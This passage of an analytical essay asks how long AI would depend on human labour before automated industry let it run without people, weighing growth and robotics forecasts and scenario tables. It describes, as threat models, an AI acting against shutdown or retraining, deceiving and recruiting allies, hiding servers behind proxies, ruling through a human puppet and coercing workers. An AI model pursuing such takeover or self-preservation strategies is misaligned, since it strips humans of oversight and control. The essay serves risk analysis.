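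Growth might also be limited by a lack of demand. One reader of the series objected that people do not want a new car every other day. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, so there is some room to grow before this becomes a problem. After that, growth would need another source of demand, such as an arms race. If two equal countries could both grow at 0.8 a year, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would have more than twice the industry of the second within two years. Fear of falling behind like this could persuade governments to keep expanding production beyond what consumers want.

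Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, objects more broadly that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but reveals "very little about its likelihood". This objection is fair, because an input-output table can show that steel mills, power plants and robots could reproduce themselves in a year, but not that anyone will develop the AI to run them, pay for the first ones, or get permission to build them.

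### Why most economists expect much less

Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* reports that output per person in the world's richest economies has grown by about 2% a year since 1900, a rate that doubles it every 35 years. The report defines explosive growth as more than 30% a year, or a doubling in under three years. Most of Binder's estimates exceed that rate.

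The best-known low forecast comes from Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and 2024 Nobel laureate. He expects AI to raise productivity by about 0.71% in total over ten years, or 0.07% a year, according to *The Companies Disrupting Your Job Are Now Proposing Rules to Protect It*, an article on a site for software developers. He calculates this by multiplying the share of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks. For example, if AI affected 5% of tasks and cut their cost by 15%, productivity would rise by 0.05 × 0.15, or 0.75%.

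The formula works well for small changes. Its result depends almost entirely on the share of tasks, and Binder objects that such a forecast holds AI at its 2023 abilities for a decade. That criticism has already proved correct for work on computers, as researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. Physical work has changed far less, and few humanoid robots work in factories or warehouses yet.

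Other sceptics start from the historical record. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that rich countries struggle to sustain even 3% annual growth, though it still expects AI to transform science and technology. On the podcast episode *Techno Prophets Try Macroeconomics*, the hosts were astonished that the default scenario of GATE, a model of AI and the economy, had world output growing 23% in 2027. Their disbelief looks justified, since 2027 is about to begin and world growth is still in low single figures. This is evidence against the model's timing more than against its claim that automation speeds up growth.

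History is a weaker guide than it seems, because every past economy depended on workers it could not manufacture. Economists who assume that machines can replace workers completely also tend to find very fast growth. *The AI Industrial Explosion* cites Robin Hanson in 2001 and Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek in 2023 as reaching results similar to Binder's. Those who forecast fast growth and those who forecast slow growth disagree mainly about whether AI will replace nearly all human work in the industries that make machines, or only help with part of it. Binder concludes that a forecast of slow growth amounts to a forecast that full automation will not happen, which is a claim about technology rather than economics.

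The two sides also measure different things over different periods. Acemoglu forecasts productivity, which depends on prices and on everything people buy, including haircuts and health care. Binder counts physical output such as steel, machines and electricity, and declines to convert it into GDP because prices would change so drastically. Acemoglu's forecast covers ten years from 2024, whereas Binder's begins when AI can do all the work, and he does not say when that will be. So AI could add very little to productivity by 2034, and industrial output could still begin doubling every year or two in the 2040s.

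## When do forecasters expect AI to run without people?

Binder's growth estimates start from the day when AI and robots can do all the work, and few people have tried to predict that date. Cotra and Lee are the main exceptions, and their central estimates are about 40 years apart. In January 2026, Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence that self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. In a later debate with Cotra, Lee put the chance at under 10% within 20 years. His median was 50 years, and he gave a 10% to 20% chance that it would never happen.

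Most other forecasts give dates for related developments. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, includes a rapid build-up of robots. Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, has described how fast robots could multiply once very capable AI exists. Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, has questions about particular robot abilities.

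Two more forecasts cover only mental work. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest views of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) poll of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events).

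| Forecaster | Date | Event | Forecast | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | January 2026 | Self-sufficient AI | Possible by early 2031, over 50% by early 2036 | Companies automate software and physical work in parallel |
| Lee | 2026 | Self-sufficient AI | Under 10% within 20 years, median 50 years, 10–20% never | It takes humanoids as cheap and durable as people |
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | AI kills humanity and carries on with robots | Mid-2030 in one of two endings, no probability | Superintelligent AI around the end of 2027 |
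| Shulman | 2023–2024 | Robot industry doubles in about a year or less | No date | Very capable AI comes first |
| Metaculus | December 2026 | Robots can build a small house alone | August 2032 | Differs by forecaster |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI replaces the best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027 | No big deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI can do all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | No big deliberate slowdown |
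| FRI panel | April–May 2026 | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical job | Median 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) | It happens this century |

### Cotra's ten years

Cotra expects AI to become much more intelligent while companies automate mines, factories and power plants. She thinks that by the time AI has the last abilities it needs to run without people, earlier systems will already run much of the AI production stack, so companies could add the newest systems quickly. She therefore expects widespread use to follow within a couple of years at most.

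She thinks the AI industry will adopt automation faster than most industries because its companies like new technology, have a lot to gain from making more chips, and face less regulation than businesses that deal directly with consumers. Researchers at AI companies have already largely stopped writing code by hand, which supports her view.

Other parts of the AI supply chain look slower to automate. Fewer than a third of data center operators would let AI adjust their cooling, and the chip industry expects automating preventive maintenance to take about eight years. Power grids and mines are heavily regulated even though consumers never visit them. A two-year lag is plausible for an AI company and perhaps for a new chip plant, but it looks optimistic for a power grid.

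Cotra's forecast also includes a route that needs few robots, in which superintelligent AI directs laboratory research and develops tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Someone who rules out this route should expect a later date than Cotra does, even if they agree with her about robots. She and Lee disagree about how fast AI could invent something so new.

### Lee's fifty years

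Lee bases his argument on two kinds of robot that were slow to spread even after they worked. About six years before the debate, he visited George Mason University in Virginia to see Starship's delivery robots. They worked well, and he wrote that they would soon be everywhere. The company has since grown a lot, but the robots are still rare. Lee isn't sure why, but he suspects that they needed more engineering to become reliable and easy to repair, and that delivering lunch earns too little to pay for the people who maintain them.

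Starship announced its millionth delivery in January 2021 and had made about nine million by October 2025, so its cumulative deliveries doubled about every 18 months. It had roughly 2,700 robots in October 2025 and planned to have 12,000 by 2027.

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, is growing faster. It opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix, Arizona, in 2020 and was giving about 100,000 paid rides a week by August 2024. In November 2026, Fortune reported more than half a million a week, so rides have doubled about once a year. But Uber handled roughly 250 million rides and deliveries a week worldwide in mid-2025, 500 times as many. At that rate of growth, Waymo would need nine more years to reach Uber's mid-2025 volume, about 15 years after its public launch.

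Regulators can also reverse such growth. According to the same Fortune article, California barred Waymo from freeways in November 2026 after several of its cars entered a construction closure. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country.

These cases fit Lee's estimate that getting from a working humanoid prototype to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots would take 10 to 20 years. They are a weaker guide to chip plants, because a robot in a locked factory doesn't meet the public and an hour of its work could be worth far more than a lunch delivery. Clara Collier made the point about profit during the debate. Robots that repair power lines would be more like Waymo's cars, because they would work beside roads and houses.

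Slow rollout also explains only part of Lee's forecast. If rollout takes 10 to 20 years and his median for self-sufficient AI is 50 years away, he must expect the prototype to take roughly 30 to 40 years. Since he would not be surprised if AI had the necessary mental abilities within ten years, most of that wait must be for a good enough body.

Lee compares the problem to building a bird. Aeroplanes are in some ways more sophisticated than birds, but nobody knows how to make a machine that flies as efficiently as a bird and can land on a branch. Human hands might be similarly hard to copy, because they can work for hours and heal after a cut. Steel and plastic can't do that, so Lee thinks matching the human body might take a different kind of technology and decades of research.

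This is the weakest part of Lee's case for such a late date, because AI needs machines that can keep one another working, not a copy of the human body. Constant repairs might cost too much for companies competing with human workers, as Lee argues, but an AI that had already lost its human workers would have no cheaper alternative.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy over decades. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption. Adoption is slow because people have to learn new habits, companies have to reorganise, and laws have to change.

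Their example from industry is the electric motor. Factory owners gained little at first from replacing one big steam engine with one big electric motor. The large gains came when they gave machines their own motors and rearranged the factory floor to suit the flow of work. The whole change took about 40 years.

Narayanan and Kapoor's view implies that self-sufficient AI is far off, though they give no date. They expect more and more human work to consist of supervising AI. People might then remain in power plants and chip factories because companies, insurers and governments want them there, even after machines could do the work. Lee expects AI to depend on people until robots improve, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor's argument could hold even with excellent robots.

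The slow spread of the electric motor is a better guide to how fast old factories will automate than to how fast new ones will. An owner with a working steam plant had good reason to wait, but someone building a new factory could plan it around electricity. The AI industry is building new plants on a huge scale, with TSMC alone adding about nine fab phases a year. However, chip makers are still filling new plants with machines that have no standard places for a robot to grip, so the industry may miss much of the chance to design its plants around robots.

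Slow adoption of new technology, like delays from permits and lawsuits, is a good reason to expect AI self-sufficiency to come late if it comes through ordinary business. It is a weaker reason to think that an AI already in power could not speed it up.

### The robot build-up in *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon becomes superintelligent. The American and Chinese governments open special economic zones where AI can build a robot industry without the usual permits. *AI 2027* estimates that converting a tenth of America's car plants might yield 100,000 robots a month, and in the scenario output is heading for a million a month in 2028. In the worse of its two endings, AI kills nearly everyone in mid-2030, and its robots carry on without them. As Planned Obsolescence notes, the AI reaches that point partly by secretly manipulating people into building what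 it needs.

A million robots a month is 12 million a year, about 190 times the rate at which makers shipped humanoids in the third quarter of 2026. Reaching that rate in two years would mean doubling output about every three months, while the fastest wartime industry in Epoch's comparison took five months to double. These comparisons are somewhat unfair, because the scenario also counts self-driving vehicles and assembly equipment as robots and assumes superintelligent planning, which no wartime government had. Still, the build-up is far faster than any precedent supports.

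In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their scenario with events in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They found that measurable AI progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. If the whole scenario slowed down that much, the mid-2030 ending would move to about 2032 or 2033. But they were grading AI progress, and robot factories could fall much further behind.

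By November, Lifland and colleagues had a reason to move their forecast earlier. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI's own contribution. From this estimate, the group calculated that AI's acceleration of research was five months ahead of the scenario.

Shulman's account resembles the scenario but gives no dates. In interviews on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023 and the 80,000 Hours Podcast in 2024, he described AI first taking over mental work and then guiding human workers through phones and headsets. In his account, car plants and other factories switch to making robots, and the robots build more factories. He thinks this industry could double in about a year or less, partly because some living things reproduce much faster, which shows that such speeds are physically possible. Davidson and Hadshar later described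 much the same path. The timing depends on when AI takes over mental work, so Shulman's account is compatible with Lee's dates.

### Metaculus and the banks

Metaculus has launched a series of robotics questions with Epoch AI. The table gives estimates for these and similar questions, all from early December 2026 except the first, which is from June and comes from Metaculus' *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer*.

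| Question | Estimate | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| When will robots on sale be able to build a personal computer alone? | August 2030 | 19 |
| When will general-purpose robots be able to build a small house alone? | August 2032 | 16 |
| Will anyone launch a $500 billion project to scale up robot manufacturing before 2031? | 80% | 31 |
| What share of precision reducers will Chinese makers ship by the end of 2030? | 67% | 11 |
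| Will an army deploy 5,000 four-legged robots in a conflict zone before 2031? | 50% | 85 |
| Will Russia or Ukraine deploy a million ground robots in one year before 2031? | 25% | 53 |

The house question is the most relevant to the barrier argument. A robot that could lay foundations, fit pipes and wire a building could probably do much of the work on a power station too. If the estimate is right, robots will be able to do this well within Cotra's ten years. But one robot crew that can build a house is very different from 20 million robots at work, and an estimate from 16 people doesn't justify much confidence.

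The $500 billion question is about money, which would help increase the number of robots. At this year's average price of about $40,000, $500 billion would buy 12.5 million humanoids. But a project can announce a budget and never spend it, so even a "yes" might not lead to many robots.

Forecasts have also changed quickly. In October 2025, Metaculus users gave a 45% chance that a general-purpose robot able to learn new tasks from video would sell for under $20,000 before 2030. By July 2026, they gave it a 74% chance. Some humanoid robots already sell for less than $20,000, so the uncertainty is whether robots at that price will be able to learn new tasks from video.

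Banks and other researchers forecast the number of humanoid robots much further ahead. Morgan Stanley projects nearly 1 billion by 2050, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Bank of America projects 3 billion by 2060, as Fortune (2026) reported. *Robot Humanoid Diprediksi Lampaui Jumlah Manusia pada 2083* (Ginanjar, 2026) describes a study by American and European researchers that projects humanoids will pass 10 billion and outnumber people in 2083.

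These forecasts can be compared by when each would pass 20 million robots, roughly the number that AI might need. The calculation assumes steady growth from about 70,000 humanoids at the end of 2026.

| Forecast | Implied doubling time | Passes 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion by 2050 | 21 months | about 2041 |
| 3 billion by 2060 | 26 months | about 2045 |
| 10 billion by 2083 | 40 months | about 2054 |

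New products usually spread fastest at the start, so all three forecasts would probably pass 20 million sooner than this. Even so, they imply much slower growth than the current rate of doubling about every seven months. They also cover only the number of robots, not what the robots can do.

Robot makers and their suppliers expect robots to gain the necessary abilities soon. *Humanoids will have their ‘GPT-3.5’ moment within 5 years* (Ang, 2026) quotes AgiBot co-founder Yao Maoqing, who expects AI for robots to reach the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, in three to five years. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in January 2026 that humanoids would match human ability that year. With less than four weeks of the year left, most humanoids still perform for audiences, greet visitors or collect data.

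Many researchers are much more doubtful, according to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, said in January that no humanoid company knew how to make its robots smart enough to be useful. Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics, which makes humanoids, rejects the idea that more training data will solve the problem.

### Why forecasts of mental ability leave the date open

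The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved earlier all year. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) moved his median for an automated coder in April from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. An automated coder is AI that a leading company would lay off all its human software engineers before giving up. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only small changes in August. But by November, after METR's estimate came out, all three expected AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of progress speeding up so much by November.

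FRI's panel gave dates about 20 years later for a similarly broad ability. It answered in April and May, before most of this evidence appeared, and its superforecasters may also be too cautious about AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. Experts did better but also underestimated it, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. The November forecast therefore deserves more weight than the panel's on mental work, although it moved a long way in three months and could move back.

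Neither forecast gives a date for self-sufficiency. FRI's question leaves out physical jobs, and the AI Futures Project's milestones cover research and white-collar work. An AI could meet both standards even if no robot could replace a pump. Cotra and Lee could both accept that AI will master office work by 2028 and still disagree by decades about when it will become self-sufficient, because Lee's doubts are mostly about robots' ability to do physical work.

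The delay between AI that can do all mental work and AI that can run without people depends on when the first arrives. If it arrived at the end of 2027, the world would have few humanoids. Even if production reached 10 million a year by the end of 2030, the top of the range that Denain and Rivière call plausible, 20 million would not be in use before about 2032. If the same AI arrived in 2047, as FRI's superforecasters expect, tens of millions of humanoids might already exist, and self-sufficiency could follow almost at once.

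Forecasts of AI's mental ability are more useful for predicting when AI could direct human labour, which, as Forethought points out, needs only mental advances. If the November forecast is right, AI could be capable of directing untrained workers through much of the production stack before 2030, but it would still need millions of them.

### What would change Cotra's and Lee's minds

Collier asked Cotra and Lee what they would watch over the next two to three years, and they largely agreed. Both want to know how many humanoids companies make and how well the robots work, especially their hands. Cotra is also watching whether robot control keeps improving, and says she would expect the robot route to take longer if it stagnated. Lee cares most about cost and ease of repair.

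Apple's tests of successive Claude models suggest that robot control has not stagnated, so Cotra has no reason yet to push her date back. Lee has less reason to bring his date forward because, although output has risen quickly, there is little evidence yet of lower prices or easier repairs, which matter most to him.

Cotra and Lee would disagree about a future in which chip plants and power stations automate most of their remaining work with fixed arms, wheeled carts and redesigned machines, while humanoids stay rare. Cotra would count this as progress towards self-sufficiency. Lee, who calls humanoids the "canary in the coal mine", would take their rarity as a sign that people were still essential. The count of essential workers that Cotra wants would help to show who was right.

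## What does the barrier argument predict on each timeline?

How long the barrier protects people depends on how soon automated industry follows AI that can attempt a takeover. Suppose such AI arrives at the end of 2027, about when Lifland and colleagues think AI might be able to do all white-collar work. Self-sufficient AI would then follow two and a half years later in *AI 2027*, about eight years later on Cotra's forecast, and nearly fifty years later on Lee's.

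| Gap | What AI still needs from people | What an observer would see |
|---|---|---|
| About three years | Millions of builders, technicians and repair crews at first, far fewer by the end | Car plants switching to robots, mass hiring of untrained workers, governments waiving permits |
| About ten years | Repairs, awkward jobs and rare expertise | Shrinking crews in chip plants and power stations, but some people in all of them |
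| Several decades | Most repair work, and a new generation to do it | AI doing most office work while robots stay rare and costly to repair |

In all three cases, the barrier stops an AI from surviving if it kills everyone. It does not stop an AI from seizing power while people go on working, and it deters only an AI that can safely wait. An AI that expects its developers to retrain it or shut it down might accept a poor chance of rebuilding industry from the ruins, because it would expect no chance if it waited.

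A longer gap makes waiting riskier for a dangerous AI because people have more chances to catch it. If they had a 10% chance of exposing it each year, it would have a 73% chance of staying hidden for three years, 35% for ten and 4% for thirty. That risk also gives the AI more reason to act before it is ready.

### A gap of about three years

Daniel Kokotajlo described the fast case in an interview with 80,000 Hours. He expects AI companies to automate their own research first, so superintelligent AI would appear while most people were still doing their usual jobs. The companies would then pay millions of untrained people to build things in special economic zones, with AI directing them. Converted car plants would make humanoid robots as well as mining and construction machines, which would gradually take over the work.

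Kokotajlo guesses that this would go about five times as fast as wartime industry did. He reasons that if Elon Musk can build up an industry twice as fast as other leading industrialists, people are nowhere near the limit, and a superintelligent AI should be at least twice as fast as Musk. This is thin evidence for a factor of five, because it concerns management, and some stages, such as ramping up a chip plant, depend little on management quality.

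An AI could make do with existing chip plants for a while, so robots are probably the tighter limit. About 200,000 humanoids might be in use at the end of 2027. To reach 20 million in three years, the number would have to grow about 4.6-fold every year. In Epoch's wartime comparison, only synthetic rubber grew that fast.

The signs of such a build-up would be hard to miss, but many would come late. If the number of robots grew 4.6-fold a year, only about 4 million of the 20 million would exist a year before the barrier fell. At that point, industry would still look heavily dependent on people, and governments would have about a year left to act.

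### A gap of about ten years

Ten years would give people time to change laws and replace systems they distrust, but for much of that time nobody would know how much protection was left.

In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes three milestones in the automation of an industry. At "adequacy", machines could barely keep producing if all the people stopped work. At "parity", losing the AI would hurt output more than losing the people. At "supremacy", output would rise if the people left. No major industry has reached even adequacy. A farm full of modern machinery, for example, still produces nothing if nobody runs it.

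The barrier falls at about the point where the AI production stack reaches adequacy, but the stack's owners would have reason to keep employing people until it reaches supremacy. People would still be doing valuable work in power stations and chip plants when AI could first do without them. Cotra adds that it will be hard to tell when AI first reaches adequacy, because no one would hand an industry over to machines that can barely run it.

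A deliberate test could settle the matter, but it might also help remove the barrier. AI Impacts considers it obviously dangerous to ask an AI to prove that it can recreate itself. Strikes, storms and epidemics would provide safer evidence. If a power company got through a month-long strike with robots and a few managers, that would be more informative than its normal headcount.

### A gap of several decades

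In the slow case, which Lee expects, the barrier would prevent extinction for a generation or more. AI would need farms, schools and hospitals as well as technicians, because new workers would have to replace today's as they retire.

An AI in power that still needed human labor would have a reason to keep people healthy, but not to let them govern themselves. If robots took decades to replace that labor, people could spend those decades repairing machines on an AI's instructions. The slow case is therefore much less reassuring to someone who mainly fears losing control than to someone who mainly fears extinction.

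All three cases assume that AI replaces people with robots, and not with the tiny self-copying machines whose likelihood Cotra and Lee dispute.

### If capable AI comes later

The barrier argument is strongest if capable AI comes soon, while industry still needs people almost everywhere. It may be weaker if capable AI comes later. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* describes the gradual path that sceptics expect, in which AI spends decades getting a little smarter, automating a little more of the economy, including chip factories, and using the gains to get smarter still. On this path, capable AI and industry that can run without people would both arrive later, and the gap between them may be short.

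The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that recommends a policy rather than predicting events, has governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Suppose, for example, that companies would finish automating the stack in 2045 without help from capable AI, and that capable AI makes the remaining work go three times as fast. If capable AI arrives in 2030, the remaining 15 years of work take five. The table uses several values for each date, and none is a forecast.

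| Capable AI arrives | Commerce alone would finish | Industry can do without people | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 2045 | 2035 | 5 years |
| 2040 | 2045 | 2041 | 20 months |
| 2040 | 2055 | 2045 | 5 years |
| 2050 | 2045 | 2045 | None |

Waiting until 2040 cuts the gap from five years to 20 months. People still gain from the delay, because they get ten more years without capable AI, and industry needs them until 2041 instead of 2035. But they would have much less time to study capable systems that still depend on them. A plan that relies on such study would have to slow robots as well. In the third row, an agreement that also delays automation by ten years restores the five-year gap.

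In the last row, commercial automation removes the barrier five years before capable AI arrives. An observer would see companies replacing workers with cheaper machines, which wouldn't look suspicious. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose influence in such a world without any sudden takeover. Voting and consumer choice have less effect on what governments and companies do as AI replaces human labour and thinking.

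### Could AI work through people?

The main reply to the barrier argument is that AI doesn't need to wait for robots, because it could get people to do the work. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient Giving, makes this case in the Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*.

He supposes that AI as capable as a human remote worker arrives in about 2036, that training it takes 10³⁰ calculations, and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ a second. The computing power used for training could then run one copy for 10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. That is enough to run roughly 300 million copies for a year each, and that many copies would equal more than 5% of the world's working-age population.

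These copies would have no hands, and people could switch off their servers. Karnofsky therefore thinks they would first need property where nobody could shut them down. They could earn money from research or financial trading, then recruit allies with deception, threats or sincere promises of good treatment later. An ally could rent a building and servers in his own name, so the authorities would have trouble spotting anything wrong. The AIs could then build robots and weapons, with help from people who might not know whom they were working for.

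Karnofsky calls the details speculative, and he assumes that the AIs cooperate with one another against people. His argument also does more to explain how AI could get a foothold than how it could keep the world's industry running. A few human allies can rent a warehouse, but AI may need tens of millions of people to run that industry today.

But the AI would not need to recruit most of those people. A technician who services gas pumps already works for wages without knowing which data center burns the gas. As long as a takeover stayed hidden, the AI would only have to let companies keep paying their staff.

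### Refusing to work

An open takeover would be harder, because people could refuse. AI Impacts accepts that an AI might enslave or persuade the workers it needs, but thinks this would be much harder than winning over a small, chosen group, because the workers live all over the world and have very different politics. Lee also hopes that people would refuse.

That hope has only limited historical support. The Netherlands, with nearly 9 million people, surrendered in May 1940 after a raid on Rotterdam that killed about 1,150, and most people kept working under the occupation. Workers in Amsterdam went on strike in February 1941, but the Germans broke the strike within days.

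The workers who could disrupt an AI fastest would also do the most harm to other people. Power crews could shut down data centers within days, but they might also cut off homes and hospitals. Chip workers could strike without endangering anyone, but the chips already in use would last for years.

Governments could also refuse by cutting off exports, as China did with magnets in 2025. If an AI needed 20 countries to keep trading, and each had a 95% chance of doing so, the chance that all 20 would is about 36% (0.95²⁰). This assumes their decisions are independent, but one refusal might encourage others, or an AI might frighten all of them at once.

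An AI could reduce this risk by concentrating its industry in one country. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* describes an AI that rules a country through a human puppet and builds robots there in about a year. That timeline looks far too short if the country lacks chip plants. The AI would also be most vulnerable during this stage, according to the post, because other countries could notice the construction and attack it.

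Planned Obsolescence suggests that people could use this weakness to watch for a takeover attempt. An AI that attempted one soon would have to take steps towards self-sufficiency, which might include large robot orders from companies with no clear owner or attempts to gain control of power plants.

### From millions of workers to thousands

Cotra argues that the threat changes once AI needs only thousands of people, because a small number of defectors or coerced workers could then meet that need. The table compares possible thresholds with Karnofsky's figure of about 5 billion working-age people.

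| People AI needs | Share of working-age people |
|---|---|
| 20 million | 1 in 250 |
| 1 million | 1 in 5,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 5 million |

An AI that needed 100,000 people could probably find enough volunteers, since very strange causes attract more than one person in 50,000. But this works only if untrained people can do the jobs. A thousand experienced fab technicians would be much harder to win over, because that is one in 25 of TSMC's technicians.

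Lee's point about geography also implies a minimum number of people. Suppose the stack had 50,000 mines, substations, factories and other sites, and each needed one person on duty at all hours. Covering each post would take at least four people working ordinary weeks, so the AI would need at least 200,000 people even if machines did 99% of the work everywhere. It could lower that number by having crews travel between sites or by abandoning the sites it needed least. The headcount could therefore fall to a dangerous level without better robots if the AI were willing to run a smaller industry.

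The longer the gap, the harder it would be for the AI to keep these people working. Over three years, ordinary wages and secrecy might be enough. Over several decades, the AI would have to control people who had time to learn how much it needed them and to organise.
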